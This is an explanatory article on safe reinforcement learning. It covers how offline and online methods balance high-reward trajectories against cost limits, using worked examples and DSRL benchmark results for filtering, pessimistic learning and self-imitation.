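# Balancing high-reward experience against safe experience when training a policy

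## Why do high-reward experience and safe experience pull a learner apart?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Training produces a policy, which takes the current situation and returns the next action or a probability for each possible action. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate penalty for breaking safety rules, which the policy has to keep low while it earns reward. The two aims often conflict because the fastest way to do a task tends to break the rules or come close to breaking them.

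A simulated car that has to reach a destination quickly arrives sooner if it passes other cars with very little room. One drive from start to finish is an episode, and its record is a trajectory. For every step, the trajectory holds the state (where the car and its neighbours are), the action (steering and throttle), the reward and the cost. The reward might measure progress along the road, and the cost might be 1 for every step spent too close to another car. A trajectory's return, R, is the sum of its rewards, and its total cost, C, is the sum of its per-step costs.

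Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful policy averages a return of 70 and a cost of 2, while a hurried policy averages a return of 95 and a cost of 30. If the designer sets the cost limit, κ, to an average of 10, the hurried policy is ruled out even though its return is higher.

An alternative is to combine both numbers into one by subtracting a fixed penalty for each close pass, but the size of that penalty is hard to choose. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) notes that when a robot must reach a target among obstacles, a low collision penalty can lead to reckless movement and a high one can discourage exploration. A designer also can't easily tell in advance which penalty would bring the average cost down to 10. With a constraint, the designer sets that limit directly, and training adjusts the penalty to meet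 it.

### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function and a separate cost function. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the task as follows, where τ is a trajectory that the policy π produces and E is the average over such trajectories:

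maximize E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Many papers also discount later rewards and costs, so that a penalty far in the future weighs less than one now. The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve the problem, maximizes E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ), where the multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's expected cost is above the limit κ and lowers it when the cost is below it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of this formulation's popularity to the fact that cost has the same mathematical form as reward. For any fixed λ, the weighted sum is an ordinary reward, so ordinary algorithms can handle it.

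The constraint limits only the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed the limit. In the driving example, a program could choose the hurried policy at random for two trips in seven and the careful policy for the other five. The average return is then about 77, against 70 for careful driving alone. The average cost is exactly 10, which satisfies the constraint even though the hurried trips average three times that limit.

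The example also shows that an average constraint can favor riskier behavior as well as tolerate an occasional bad episode. If slack remains under the limit and a riskier policy earns more, mixing in some of that policy raises the return. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved that when unsafe policies can earn more than safe ones and the class of policies is rich enough, the best safe policy has an expected cost of exactly κ, the limit. This leaves no safety margin, and they note that the result holds in expectation, not for each trajectory.

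Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraint formulations, including stricter ones that require the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or apply limits at every step. *Saute RL* (2022) develops the probability-1 version and describes it as much stronger than a limit on average cost. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, object that a limit on expected cost bounds the sum of violations but doesn't address violations at individual states. They instead use feasible states, from which at least one policy can satisfy the constraint at every later step.

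An average limit can still give a guarantee about single episodes if it is tight enough. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so an average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode guarantees that at most one episode in twenty contains a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cumulative constraint that caps the probability of a violation in this way, apart from a small error due to discounting, and notes that the two constraints are not equivalent. A policy that gets into danger in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays there for a hundred steps, rarely has a violation but fails the tight limit because it averages one unsafe step per episode. When the limit is 10, as in the driving example, the inequality gives no useful bound, because a probability is never larger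 than 1.

### Learning from a fixed record

In most research on safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns online. It acts, collects new trajectories, updates its policy and repeats. A crash during training is harmless in a simulator but can cause real harm on a road, and an agent that has not yet learned which actions are dangerous will sometimes take them. Offline learning avoids this by training on a fixed set of trajectories that people or other policies have already produced, so the learned policy acts in the environment only after training.

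Behaviour cloning is the simplest offline method. Pham and colleagues trace it to work by Pomerleau in 1991 and describe it as supervised learning with recorded states as inputs and recorded actions as outputs. In the driving example, the network learns to reproduce what the driver did given where the cars were. Training doesn't use rewards or costs, so they can influence the result only through the choice of trajectories to copy. This makes behaviour cloning the cleanest setting for studying that choice. Two standard comparisons are BC-All, which copies every trajectory, and BC-Safe, which copies only those whose cost is within the limit. BC-Safe tends to stay within the limit but earn less reward than BC-All, which tends to exceed it.

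Other offline methods try to improve on the recorded behaviour. They typically train a value function, which estimates how much reward or cost will follow a given action in a given state. The estimates are reasonable for actions that occur in the data, but for other actions the function has to extrapolate. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select actions whose value is overestimated. An online agent would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it, so the error remains.

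A limit on cost makes the problem worse. In the benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues observe that small biases rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning, but that with a limit, underestimating cost leads to a risky policy and overestimating it leads to an overly cautious one.

For this reason, many offline methods add a second constraint that keeps the new policy π close to the behaviour policy π_β, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. Keswani and colleagues write this constraint as D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the two policies and ε is the largest difference the designer allows.

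That protection also creates the conflict between high-reward and safe experience. A policy held close to examples of reckless or timid driving will be somewhat reckless or timid itself, whatever the reward and cost functions favour. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) call this the safe dataset mismatch problem in *OASIS*. They add that the mismatch is common because the best safe policy is rarely available to collect the data.

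### The cost-reward plot

Researchers usually inspect a dataset with a scatter plot that shows each trajectory as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. A vertical line at the cost limit κ separates trajectories within the limit from those over it. A designer would like the data to have high return and stay within the limit. Often the highest return at each cost rises as cost increases, so the trajectories with the highest returns are over the limit.

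Liu and colleagues call policies on that side "tempting" in their 2022 paper on perturbed observations, where they studied how false sensor readings can push a safe policy into unsafe behaviour. They define a tempting policy as one with a higher expected return than the best safe policy. The definition does not mention cost, but it implies that every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no safe policy can have a higher return than the best safe one. Whether any tempting policies exist depends on κ. If the limit is generous enough, the highest-return policy is itself safe, and the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

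Yao and colleagues added a counterpart, the conservative policy, which has a lower expected return and a lower expected cost than the best safe policy. In the driving example, if the best safe policy averages a return of 80 and a cost of 10, the hurried policy (95 and 30) is tempting and the careful one (70 and 2) is conservative. They also call a dataset tempting or conservative according to the policy that collected it.

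The words need more care when applied to single trajectories, because the proof covers only averages. One trajectory can have a very high return and no cost through luck. Liu and colleagues found such cases in navigation tasks with random layouts, where an episode sometimes starts with a clear path to the goal. An agent driving the same way might hit an obstacle in the next layout. A trajectory therefore counts as tempting only if its return is above the best safe policy's average and its cost is above the limit. A point on the plot with high return and low cost may come from a good policy or an easy start, and the plot alone doesn't show which.

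### The DSRL benchmark

Most of the experiments on filtering and weighting experience use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators.

| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | Robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects, circle, or run under a speed limit | 20, 40, 80 |
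| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | Balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives through traffic on roads of varying difficulty | 10, 20, 40 |

In MetaDrive, collisions, leaving the road and speeding all incur cost. The conflict is simplest in SafetyGymnasium's velocity tasks. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these tasks as rewarding forward progress and adding cost once speed passes a set limit, so going faster earns more reward but also incurs cost above that limit.

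To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe-learning algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit, which produced behaviour from timid to reckless. For the driving tasks, they also varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. They then pooled the trajectories and used a density filter to thin out crowded regions of the cost-reward plot. The result covers the plot much more evenly than a log from one deployed system probably would. The full DSRL data therefore includes at least a few trajectories of every kind, which some methods need and other datasets may lack.

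In the plots, the highest return at each cost generally rises with cost in BulletSafetyGym, the velocity tasks and most of MetaDrive. The pattern is not clear in the randomized Goal, Button and Push tasks because of the lucky starts. The trade-off is still visible in the training curves of the policies that generated the data, because each point averages several episodes.

Liu and colleagues also tested this pull directly, using the benchmark's filters to damage the data on purpose. In one experiment they removed the upper half of returns from the low-cost half of the plot, leaving a tempting dataset. In another they did the same to the high-cost half. In BulletSafetyGym, the tempting dataset usually produced policies with high reward and high cost, while the second dataset tended to lower the cost. The tasks and algorithms were the same throughout, so the difference came from the data.

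DSRL reports two scores for a policy. With R_π and C_π as the policy's average return and cost in test episodes, they are:

normalized reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalized cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

The values r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest recorded returns for the task. They stay fixed when a filter changes the dataset, and a policy whose return falls outside that range scores below 0 or above 1. The ε in the cost score is unrelated to the ε above. It is a small positive number when κ is 0, to prevent division by zero, and 0 otherwise. If recorded returns run from 100 to 600, a policy with a return of 400 has a normalized reward of 0.6. If it incurs a cost of 30 under a limit of 20, its normalized cost is 1.5, and any value above 1 is a violation. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the first version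 of the benchmark paper, multiplies the reward formula by 100, so some later papers may report 0.6 as 60.

Each published DSRL result averages 180 test episodes, 20 for each combination of three cost limits and three random seeds. The lowest limit is the hardest to meet because it leaves few safe trajectories to learn from and many unsafe ones with high reward. Averaging can hide a failure at that limit. For example, a SafetyGymnasium policy that incurred a cost of 24 at all three limits would have normalized costs of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.7, which counts as safe in the results table even though the policy breaks the strictest limit. Averaging over tasks can also hide failures. *DexDICE* (2026), an imitation method tested on a re-curated version of the 38 tasks, keeps its average cost below the limit in all three simulators but satisfies the limit on only 31 tasks.

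Later papers keep the average-cost convention, but some use different limits. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) counts a policy as within budget when its mean cost is at most 20 or 25, depending on the task. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the BulletSafetyGym tasks at a single limit of 5, half the lowest limit in the original benchmark. A normalized cost of 0.9 means a raw cost of 4.5 in that paper but can mean 36 in the original, so two policies with the same normalized cost may behave very differently.

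## What happens if the learner copies only safe trajectories?

The most direct way to stop a policy from imitating unsafe episodes is to delete them before training, as BC-Safe does. How much reward the policy loses depends on the filter's threshold, which the designer can set at a level other than the safety limit.

### Five trajectories and four filters

Suppose that a dataset holds five kinds of trajectory in equal numbers, with these returns and costs:

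(R, C) = (10, 60), (8, 35), (6, 18), (4, 8), (2, 0)

The cost limit κ is 20. Assume for now that the clone reproduces each kind of trajectory as often as it occurs in the data the filter keeps. The clone's average return and cost then equal the averages over that data.

| Filter | Share of data kept | Average return | Average cost | Within the limit of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BC-All) | 100% | 6 | 24.2 | No |
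| C ≤ 20 (BC-Safe) | 60% | 4 | 8.7 | Yes |
| C ≤ 35 | 80% | 5 | 15.3 | Yes |
| C ≤ 20 and R ≥ 6 | 20% | 6 | 18 | Yes |

BC-Safe incurs less than half of the allowed cost, but its return is a third lower than BC-All's. Much of this drop comes from the overly cautious (2, 0) trajectories, which the policy copies as often as the better (6, 18) ones.

Raising the filter threshold to 35 lets in trajectories that individually exceed the cost limit, yet the policy still satisfies the limit on average and earns more reward than BC-Safe. This is possible because the cost limit κ applies to the policy's average cost, while the filter threshold applies to each trajectory. A quarter of this policy's episodes have a cost of 35, so the looser filter doesn't suit a designer who needs every episode to stay within 20.

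The looser filter also works only for some mixes of data. If the (8, 35) trajectories were three times as common, the same filter would give an average cost of 21.8, which is over the limit. A threshold of 20 is safe for any mix, because costs that are all at most 20 can't average more than 20. As long as copying is perfect, κ is the loosest cost threshold with this guarantee.

Also requiring trajectories to reach a minimum return produces a policy that matches BC-All's return at a cost of 18. But this leaves a fifth of the data to learn from, and the policy's cost is only 2 below the limit. If copying errors raised that cost by an eighth, the policy would exceed the limit, whereas BC-Safe's cost would have to more than double to do so.

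None of these filters gives the best possible result. If the designer could choose the frequencies freely, the best mixture of the five within the limit would be 15 parts of (6, 18) to 2 parts of (8, 35). Its average cost is exactly 20 and its average return is 6 + 2 × 2/17, or about 6.24. A higher return within the limit would need behaviour that the data don't contain.

The assumption about frequencies doesn't require the clone to replay whole trajectories. The clone chooses an action in each state, so where two recorded trajectories pass through the same state, it may start along one and finish along the other. An exact copy would still have the right averages, because these depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state at each step. The averages are wrong when the copy is inexact or when the kept trajectories reflect unusually good luck.

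### BC-All and BC-Safe on the 38 tasks

In 2023, Liu and colleagues ran both methods on all of DSRL. BC-Safe filtered trajectories by each of a task's three cost limits in turn, so a stricter limit also left fewer trajectories to learn from. The last two columns below are counts from their task-by-task results.

| Simulator | BC-All reward | BC-All cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost | Tasks over the limit, BC-All | Tasks over the limit, BC-Safe |
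|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 15 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Copying only safe trajectories (BC-Safe) kept the average cost within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with 7 when the learner copied all trajectories. The benchmark paper's table shows BC-Safe exceeding the limit on seven tasks, although the paper's commentary describes it as below the limit on every task.

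BC-Safe loses the most reward in MetaDrive, where it scores less than half as much as BC-All. Its average cost there is 0.58, but one task, a hard road with sparse traffic, raises that average with a cost of 3.25. The other eight tasks average about 0.24, only a quarter of the allowed cost. BC-Safe similarly leaves most of its allowance unused in the five-trajectory example.

In some velocity tasks, the filter barely reduces reward. The four-legged Ant robot earns 0.98 with or without it, while its cost falls from 3.72 to 0.29 with the filter. Walker2d, a two-legged robot, also keeps its reward of 0.79 as its cost falls from 3.88 to 0.04. But the one-legged Hopper's reward drops from 0.65 to 0.36, so the average loss of reward is a poor guide to how a filter will affect a particular task.

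A more recent rerun supports the general pattern in these 2023 figures. *Certified Safety Curation* retrained BC-Safe on 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks with five random seeds and a single cost limit per task, 20 for the velocity tasks and 25 for the others. BC-Safe met the limit on 12 tasks and BC-All on 2. BC-Safe's three failures were the swimming robot Swimmer (a cost of 37 against 20), PointButton2 (33 against 25) and PointCircle2 (44 against 25). The same three tasks had the highest BC-Safe costs among these 15 in 2023, at 1.07, 1.10 and 0.99 times the limit.

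Results for individual tasks are less stable. For Walker2d, BC-All's 2023 score corresponds to a raw cost of about 133, but its cost in the rerun was 10. The 2023 figure had a wide spread, and the rerun trained BC-All only once, so neither number is strong evidence. The rerun also left out MetaDrive and the CarCircle tasks, where BC-Safe's largest failures had occurred.

The reward is low partly because the clone has to match the frequencies in the data. A learner could instead stay within the situations that safe trajectories cover but favour the more rewarding behaviour among them. In the example, it could then choose (6, 18) every time instead of averaging it with (4, 8) and (2, 0). *DexDICE* uses this kind of constraint and attributes its better results than two frequency-matching methods to the constraint. On its version of the 38 tasks, matching the distribution of safe demonstrations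 moved the policy towards safe but mediocre behaviour.

### Why a copy of safe data can be unsafe

On CarCircle2, BC-Safe's average cost was 3.38 times the limit, even though it was trained only on trajectories within the limit. If it had copied them exactly, its average cost could not have exceeded the limit.

A policy trained to copy safe trajectories never matches the recorded actions perfectly. If it steers slightly too wide, the next state differs a little from those in the data, so its next action is likely to be a little worse, and the deviation can grow. Eventually the policy reaches states that are absent from the safe data, and it hasn't learned how to get back. Filtering can make this worse because some of the deleted trajectories may have shown how to return to the safe region after leaving it.

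The circle tasks are a good setting for studying this kind of failure. In the BulletSafetyGym version, as Keswani and colleagues describe it, the agent earns reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. If every step outside that region adds cost, one uncorrected drift can use up the cost limit for the whole episode.

Long episodes magnify the problem. Take a deliberately pessimistic case in which a clone has a probability ε of slipping at each step, never recovers, and pays a cost of 1 at the slip and at every later step. Over an episode of T steps its expected cost is approximately

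εT² / 2

as long as εT is small. With ε = 0.0001, an episode of 200 steps has an expected cost of about 2, and an episode of 1,000 steps has one of about 48. The episode is five times as long and the cost is roughly 24 times as high, because a longer episode has more chances for a slip and more time to pay for it. Real policies often recover, so this is close to a worst case.

The benchmark results fit this account. SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym define their circle tasks almost identically, but SafetyGymnasium uses longer horizons and shorter simulation steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why many methods stay safe in one simulator but not the other. With a simulated car, BC-Safe had a cost of 0.84 in BulletSafetyGym, and 1.38 and 3.38 at SafetyGymnasium's two difficulty levels. The simulators differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the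 effect of episode length.

MetaDrive's 3.25 is harder to explain. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025), whose method also learns from the rejected trajectories, gives the same figures with their spreads: 3.38 ± 1.3 for CarCircle2 and 3.25 ± 0.1 for the MetaDrive task. The narrow spread on the MetaDrive task suggests that the high cost didn't come from a single bad run. But BC-Safe's costs on the other eight driving tasks are between 0.14 and 0.40, even on hard roads with heavier traffic. Copying error could produce such an outlier, but it doesn't explain why the cost is high only for this combination of road and traffic level.

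*Certified Safety Curation* attributes BC-Safe's violations in the rerun to two causes. The large violations, such as Swimmer's, come from copying error. Others occur because the filter accepts every trajectory within the limit equally. With a limit of 25, it keeps a trajectory with a cost of 24 as readily as one with a cost of 2. If much of the kept data lies just under the limit, a small copying error is enough to push the policy over it.

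The same paper pooled test episodes from the 15 tasks and estimated the probability that a single episode exceeds the limit as 0.243 for BC-Safe and 0.627 for BC-All. No trajectory in BC-Safe's training data exceeded the limit, so all of its violations arose in turning that data into a policy.

Luck is another cause, and it would remain even if copying were perfect. Suppose a hurried driver always drives the same way, but meets heavy traffic in half of the episodes, at a cost of 60 each, and no traffic in the rest, at no cost. A filter that only keeps episodes with a cost of 20 or less will keep only the ones without traffic. The kept data have an average cost of 0, but a clone that drives the same way will average about 30 when it meets traffic as often as the driver did. The random layouts of the Goal and Button tasks allow this kind of luck, which may partly explain why BC-Safe exceeded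 the limit on PointButton2 in both sets of runs.

Filtering also leaves less data, which can raise cost by itself. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of the datasets, most algorithms had lower costs with more trajectories. The rerun showed a similar pattern on Swimmer, where a filter based on learned safety scores gave a policy with an average cost of 15, while a stricter cut on the same kind of scores left fewer trajectories and gave a cost of 59. The uncertainty on the second figure is about as large as the figure itself, so this is only weak evidence that tightening a filter won't always make the policy safer.

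BC-Safe's advantage doesn't come from its smaller dataset. *Certified Safety Curation* compared other ways of choosing the same number of trajectories as the safe subset contains. Choosing at random produced policies that exceeded the cost limit on 14 of the 15 tasks, and choosing the highest returns did so on all 15. Choosing the lowest returns kept policies within it on 8 tasks, which is expected where low return and low cost go together. But it failed badly on four of the five velocity tasks, even though the chosen trajectories had low costs. A designer therefore has to measure the cloned policy's cost, because low-cost training data can still produce a high-cost policy.

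### Deleting costly steps instead of whole trajectories

BC-Safe discards every step of an episode that exceeds the limit, including the harmless ones. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead deleted only the transitions (recorded steps from one state to the next) with a non-zero cost. They then ran ordinary offline reinforcement learning on the remaining data, without a cost function or a cost limit. If each violation in the five-trajectory example costs 1, this filter removes 60 steps from the (10, 60) trajectory and keeps the rest.

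The method relies on pessimism, which in offline learning means assuming a poor outcome for actions that lead outside the data. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, even when given no constraint, approximately solves the constrained problem of maximizing reward while staying among the recorded states and actions over the long run. They call this a survival instinct. Once the unsafe steps are removed, the algorithm avoids violations as it avoids anything else outside the data. If the remaining data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay among them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. The theory doesn't cover how hard it is to find such a policy in practice.

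Plain cloning has no such protection because it doesn't look ahead. Each recorded action may be harmless but still lead towards the point where the data stop. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touched lava ended early. A clone of the data failed, but a pessimistic learner that treated the shortened trajectories as the worst outcomes reached the key, even when the researchers replaced the true reward with zeros, random numbers or its negative.

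Results on DSRL confirm that cutting trajectories into segments before cloning them is risky. In *Certified Safety Curation*, policies cloned from short segments that had passed a safety filter met the safety limit on only 2 of 15 tasks, compared with 12 for policies cloned from whole trajectories.

Li and colleagues tested two pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, on SafetyGymnasium's 16 Button, Circle, Goal and Push tasks. Neither algorithm takes a cost limit as input, so the researchers divided the raw cost by 34.29, which gives the same result as dividing it by each of the benchmark's limits (20, 40 and 80) and averaging. The table shows normalized reward and cost for each kind of task, averaged here over its four versions, beside the 2023 results for BC-Safe.

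| Task | ATAC reward / cost | PSPI reward / cost | BC-Safe reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.01 / 1.05 | 0.03 / 1.12 | 0.07 / 0.78 |
| Circle | 0.58 / 4.68 | 0.54 / 4.29 | 0.45 / 1.48 |
| Goal | 0.47 / 1.31 | 0.42 / 1.32 | 0.28 / 0.53 |
| Push | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.50 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the filter performs comparably to the best specialized algorithm on each task and generally gives low costs outside the circle tasks. They are right on that comparison, since ATAC met the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks and the best specialized algorithm for each task met it on 7. But they left behaviour cloning out of the comparison, and BC-Safe had met the limit on 13 tasks. PSPI met it on 6, the same six on which BC-All was already safe. The setup also favoured the new method, because the researchers tried four settings of each algorithm per task and reported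 the best one, as the benchmark's procedure allows.

On the nine tasks where ATAC stayed within the limit, its average reward was 0.25, compared with 0.16 for BC-Safe. This fits the idea behind the method, which keeps the harmless parts of fast episodes and can choose among them.

The circle tasks were the clearest failure. ATAC's costs on the two CarCircle tasks were 5.51 and 5.96, compared with 4.39 and 6.44 for cloning the entire dataset, so deleting the costly steps barely helped. Li and colleagues suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these datasets, since other methods struggle with them too. Another possible reason is that the deletion leaves fast arcs that end at the edge of the safe region. The missing steps are then the only evidence that the car should have turned earlier, and if the algorithm's value estimates are slightly too high there, the policy will follow the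 arc out of the region. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect a more careful filter to do better.

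## How can the thresholds move as the learner improves?

A fixed filter threshold can work for a fixed dataset, but an online learner keeps producing new trajectories, and a return that was exceptional early in training may be ordinary later. If the threshold stays low, the learner ends up copying its own average behaviour. If it starts too high, the learner has nothing to copy. Some online methods therefore set the threshold from the learner's own results.

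### Repeating the best past episodes

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, gave an agent a memory of its past episodes and trained it to repeat the actions that had turned out better than expected. For each recorded step, the method compares R, here the discounted return from that step onwards, with V(s), the agent's current estimate of the return from that state. The imitation loss is:

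−log π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

An action whose return exceeded the estimate V(s) by 10 has twice the weight of one whose return exceeded it by 5, and an action whose return fell short has no effect. As the agent improves, V(s) rises and fewer old episodes exceed it, so the threshold rises without anyone choosing a number.

Self-imitation helps most when success is rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an ordinary agent sometimes picked up a key by chance but didn't learn to do so consistently. An agent using self-imitation quickly learned to get the key, and then reached the door that the key opens. Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96% to 139% of a human player's.

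An agent that never succeeds has nothing to imitate. In the game Venture, the agent never received a positive reward and learned nothing useful. Early success can also keep an agent from finding a larger reward. Oh and colleagues built a small grid world with two apples near the start and a treasure behind a locked door, and many agents learned to collect only the apples. The only agent that consistently reached the treasure combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) similarly reports that language-model agents' behaviour loses variety under self-imitation, and uses a training schedule to counter this.

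The loss has no cost term, so the agent imitates an unsafe shortcut as readily as any other success. Take the five equally common trajectories from the previous section, (10, 60), (8, 35), (6, 18), (4, 8) and (2, 0), with a cost limit of 20. Suppose the agent chooses among them at the first step and its value estimate, which serves as the threshold, equals the mean return of 6. It then imitates (10, 60) with weight 4 and (8, 35) with weight 2, and ignores the three trajectories within the limit. A policy matching those weights would have an average return of 9.3 and an average cost of 51.7. Once the threshold rises to 9.3, the agent imitates only (10, 60), the most tempting trajectory in the data, whose cost is three times the limit.

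Self-imitation also improved a standard algorithm on three simulated robots, Swimmer, Walker2d and Ant. The same robots appear in SafetyGymnasium's velocity tasks, where a policy that earned more reward by moving faster could violate the velocity limit.

### Sorting trajectories into good and bad

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, add a cost test to self-imitation and also train the agent to avoid its failures. Their method, SIM, starts from a policy that another algorithm has already trained. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of trajectories, and SIM labels them as follows:

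- Good: R ≥ R_G and C ≤ κ
- Bad: R < R_B or C > κ

A trajectory gets neither label if it is within the cost limit and its return lies between R_B and R_G. SIM adds the labelled trajectories to a good set and a bad set, which both grow during training.

At the start of each round, SIM resets R_B to the batch's mean return minus one standard deviation. If returns follow a bell curve, about 16% of the batch falls below that value. A return too high to be labeled bad early in training can therefore be labeled bad later, when the rest of the batch has improved.

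In the five-trajectory example, the returns have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, so R_B is about 3.2. If R_G is 6, only (6, 18) is good. The two trajectories over the limit are bad, and so is (2, 0), which is within the limit but has a return below R_B. (4, 8) gets no label. BC-Safe copies (2, 0) as often as it copies (6, 18).

R_G moves much less than R_B. In the abstract of the published version (AAAI, March 2024), Hoang and colleagues describe the reward threshold as varying with learning, but their appendix lists R_G as fixed at the starting policy's mean return. The values they used are close to that mean but often slightly higher. In SafetyCarButton, where a simulated car has to reach the correct button, the thresholds were 7, 9 and 15 for starting policies with mean returns of 5.3, 8.9 and 14.4.

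They also capped R_B, in the main experiments at R_G/2 or R_G − 5, whichever was higher. With R_G at 15, for example, R_B could not rise above 10. Without a cap, R_B could overtake R_G, and some trajectories would be both good and bad. But once R_B reaches the cap, the thresholds stop moving, and a return just above R_G gets the same label as one far above it.

### Turning the labels into a training signal

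SIM does not directly clone the good set. It trains a classifier, K, that looks at a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the bad set or from a half-and-half mixture of the good set and the current policy's behaviour. If p_bad and p_mix are the frequencies of that state-action pair in the two sources, the best possible classifier outputs:

K = p_bad / (p_bad + p_mix)

The policy then receives a reward of ln((1 − K)/K), which equals ln(p_mix/p_bad). Suppose braking late before a bend makes up 6% of the steps in the bad set and 2% in the mixture. K is then 0.75, and the reward is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. A harmless action that is equally common in both sets earns a reward of 0, so SIM does not punish it for appearing in an unsafe episode. Hoang and colleagues print the ratio upside down in the main text, which would reward the policy for resembling the bad set, but their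 appendix has it the right way up.

An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm maximizes the sum of these signals over the episode. The task's own reward and cost aren't in that sum, so they affect the policy only through the labels. This makes the method unusually dependent on its thresholds. It also lets SIM work without a cost function, as long as something can identify the trajectories that broke the limit. Hoang and colleagues tested this on two tasks, starting from a policy trained without constraints, and reported safe policies with competitive rewards.

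SIM needs some good trajectories to start. If every trajectory in the first batches exceeds the limit, the good set is empty and the classifier has to compare the bad set with the current policy's behaviour. These are nearly the same trajectories, so the signal is close to 0 everywhere and gives the policy little direction. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't work where trajectories within the limit are hard to generate, for example when the limit is strict.

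### What the proof guarantees

Hoang and colleagues support the method with a proof about a simpler procedure, which deletes the bad trajectories and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. They illustrate it with a small environment with four possible trajectories. The costs in this table are sums of the per-state costs they list.

| Trajectory | Return | Cost | Probability before | Probability after |
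|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Trajectory 1 is over the limit and has a return below the average of 3.5, so the procedure deletes it, which raises the average return to 3.6. Using the listed costs, the average cost falls from 1.83 to 1.4, but Hoang and colleagues report a fall from 2 to 1.6. The table probably contains a misprint, because their figures would be correct if one state on trajectory 2 had a cost of 2 instead of 1. The average cost falls by about 0.4 either way.

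The new policy is better than the old one but not the best available. Splitting the probability of trajectory 1 equally between trajectories 2 and 3 would give an average return of 3.75, and always following trajectory 3 would give 5.

Proposition 1 in the paper generalizes the example. Let R̄ be the starting policy's average return, P(τ) the probability that it produces trajectory τ, and P(B) the total probability of the deleted set B. Deleting B changes the average return by:

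Σ P(τ)(R̄ − R(τ)) / (1 − P(B)), summed over the trajectories in B

In the example this is (1/6 × 0.5)/(5/6), or 0.1. If every deleted trajectory earns no more than the average return, no term in the sum is negative and the return can't fall. If the starting policy's average cost is within κ and every deleted trajectory has a cost above κ, the average cost can't rise. The trajectories deleted in Proposition 1 therefore all have costs above κ and returns no higher than average.

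SIM's definition of a bad trajectory is broader, because either fault is enough, and this matters for tempting trajectories. Suppose a starting policy produces a return of 6 and a cost of 10 in nine episodes out of ten, and a return of 10 and a cost of 60 in the tenth. Its average return is 6.4 and its average cost is 15, within a limit of 20. Under Proposition 1, that tenth episode would be kept because its return is above average, so the guarantee that reward won't fall doesn't cover deleting it. SIM labels it as bad, and deleting it lowers the average return to 6 and the average cost to 10.

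When return and cost rise together, there may be no trajectories to delete under Proposition 1. In the earlier example, none of the five trajectories has both a cost over the limit of 20 and a return at or below the mean of 6. The proposition couldn't guarantee a safe policy there anyway, because the mixture's average cost starts at 24.2, above the limit.

The main experiments probably fall outside Proposition 1 for the same reason. Hoang and colleagues trained their starting policies under a limit of 28 and then applied a limit of 18, so the starting policies were probably over the new limit. Their Proposition 3 covers starting policies that exceed the limit. If the procedure deletes every trajectory whose cost is above κ, the average cost of the rest is at most κ, but the proposition does not guarantee anything about reward.

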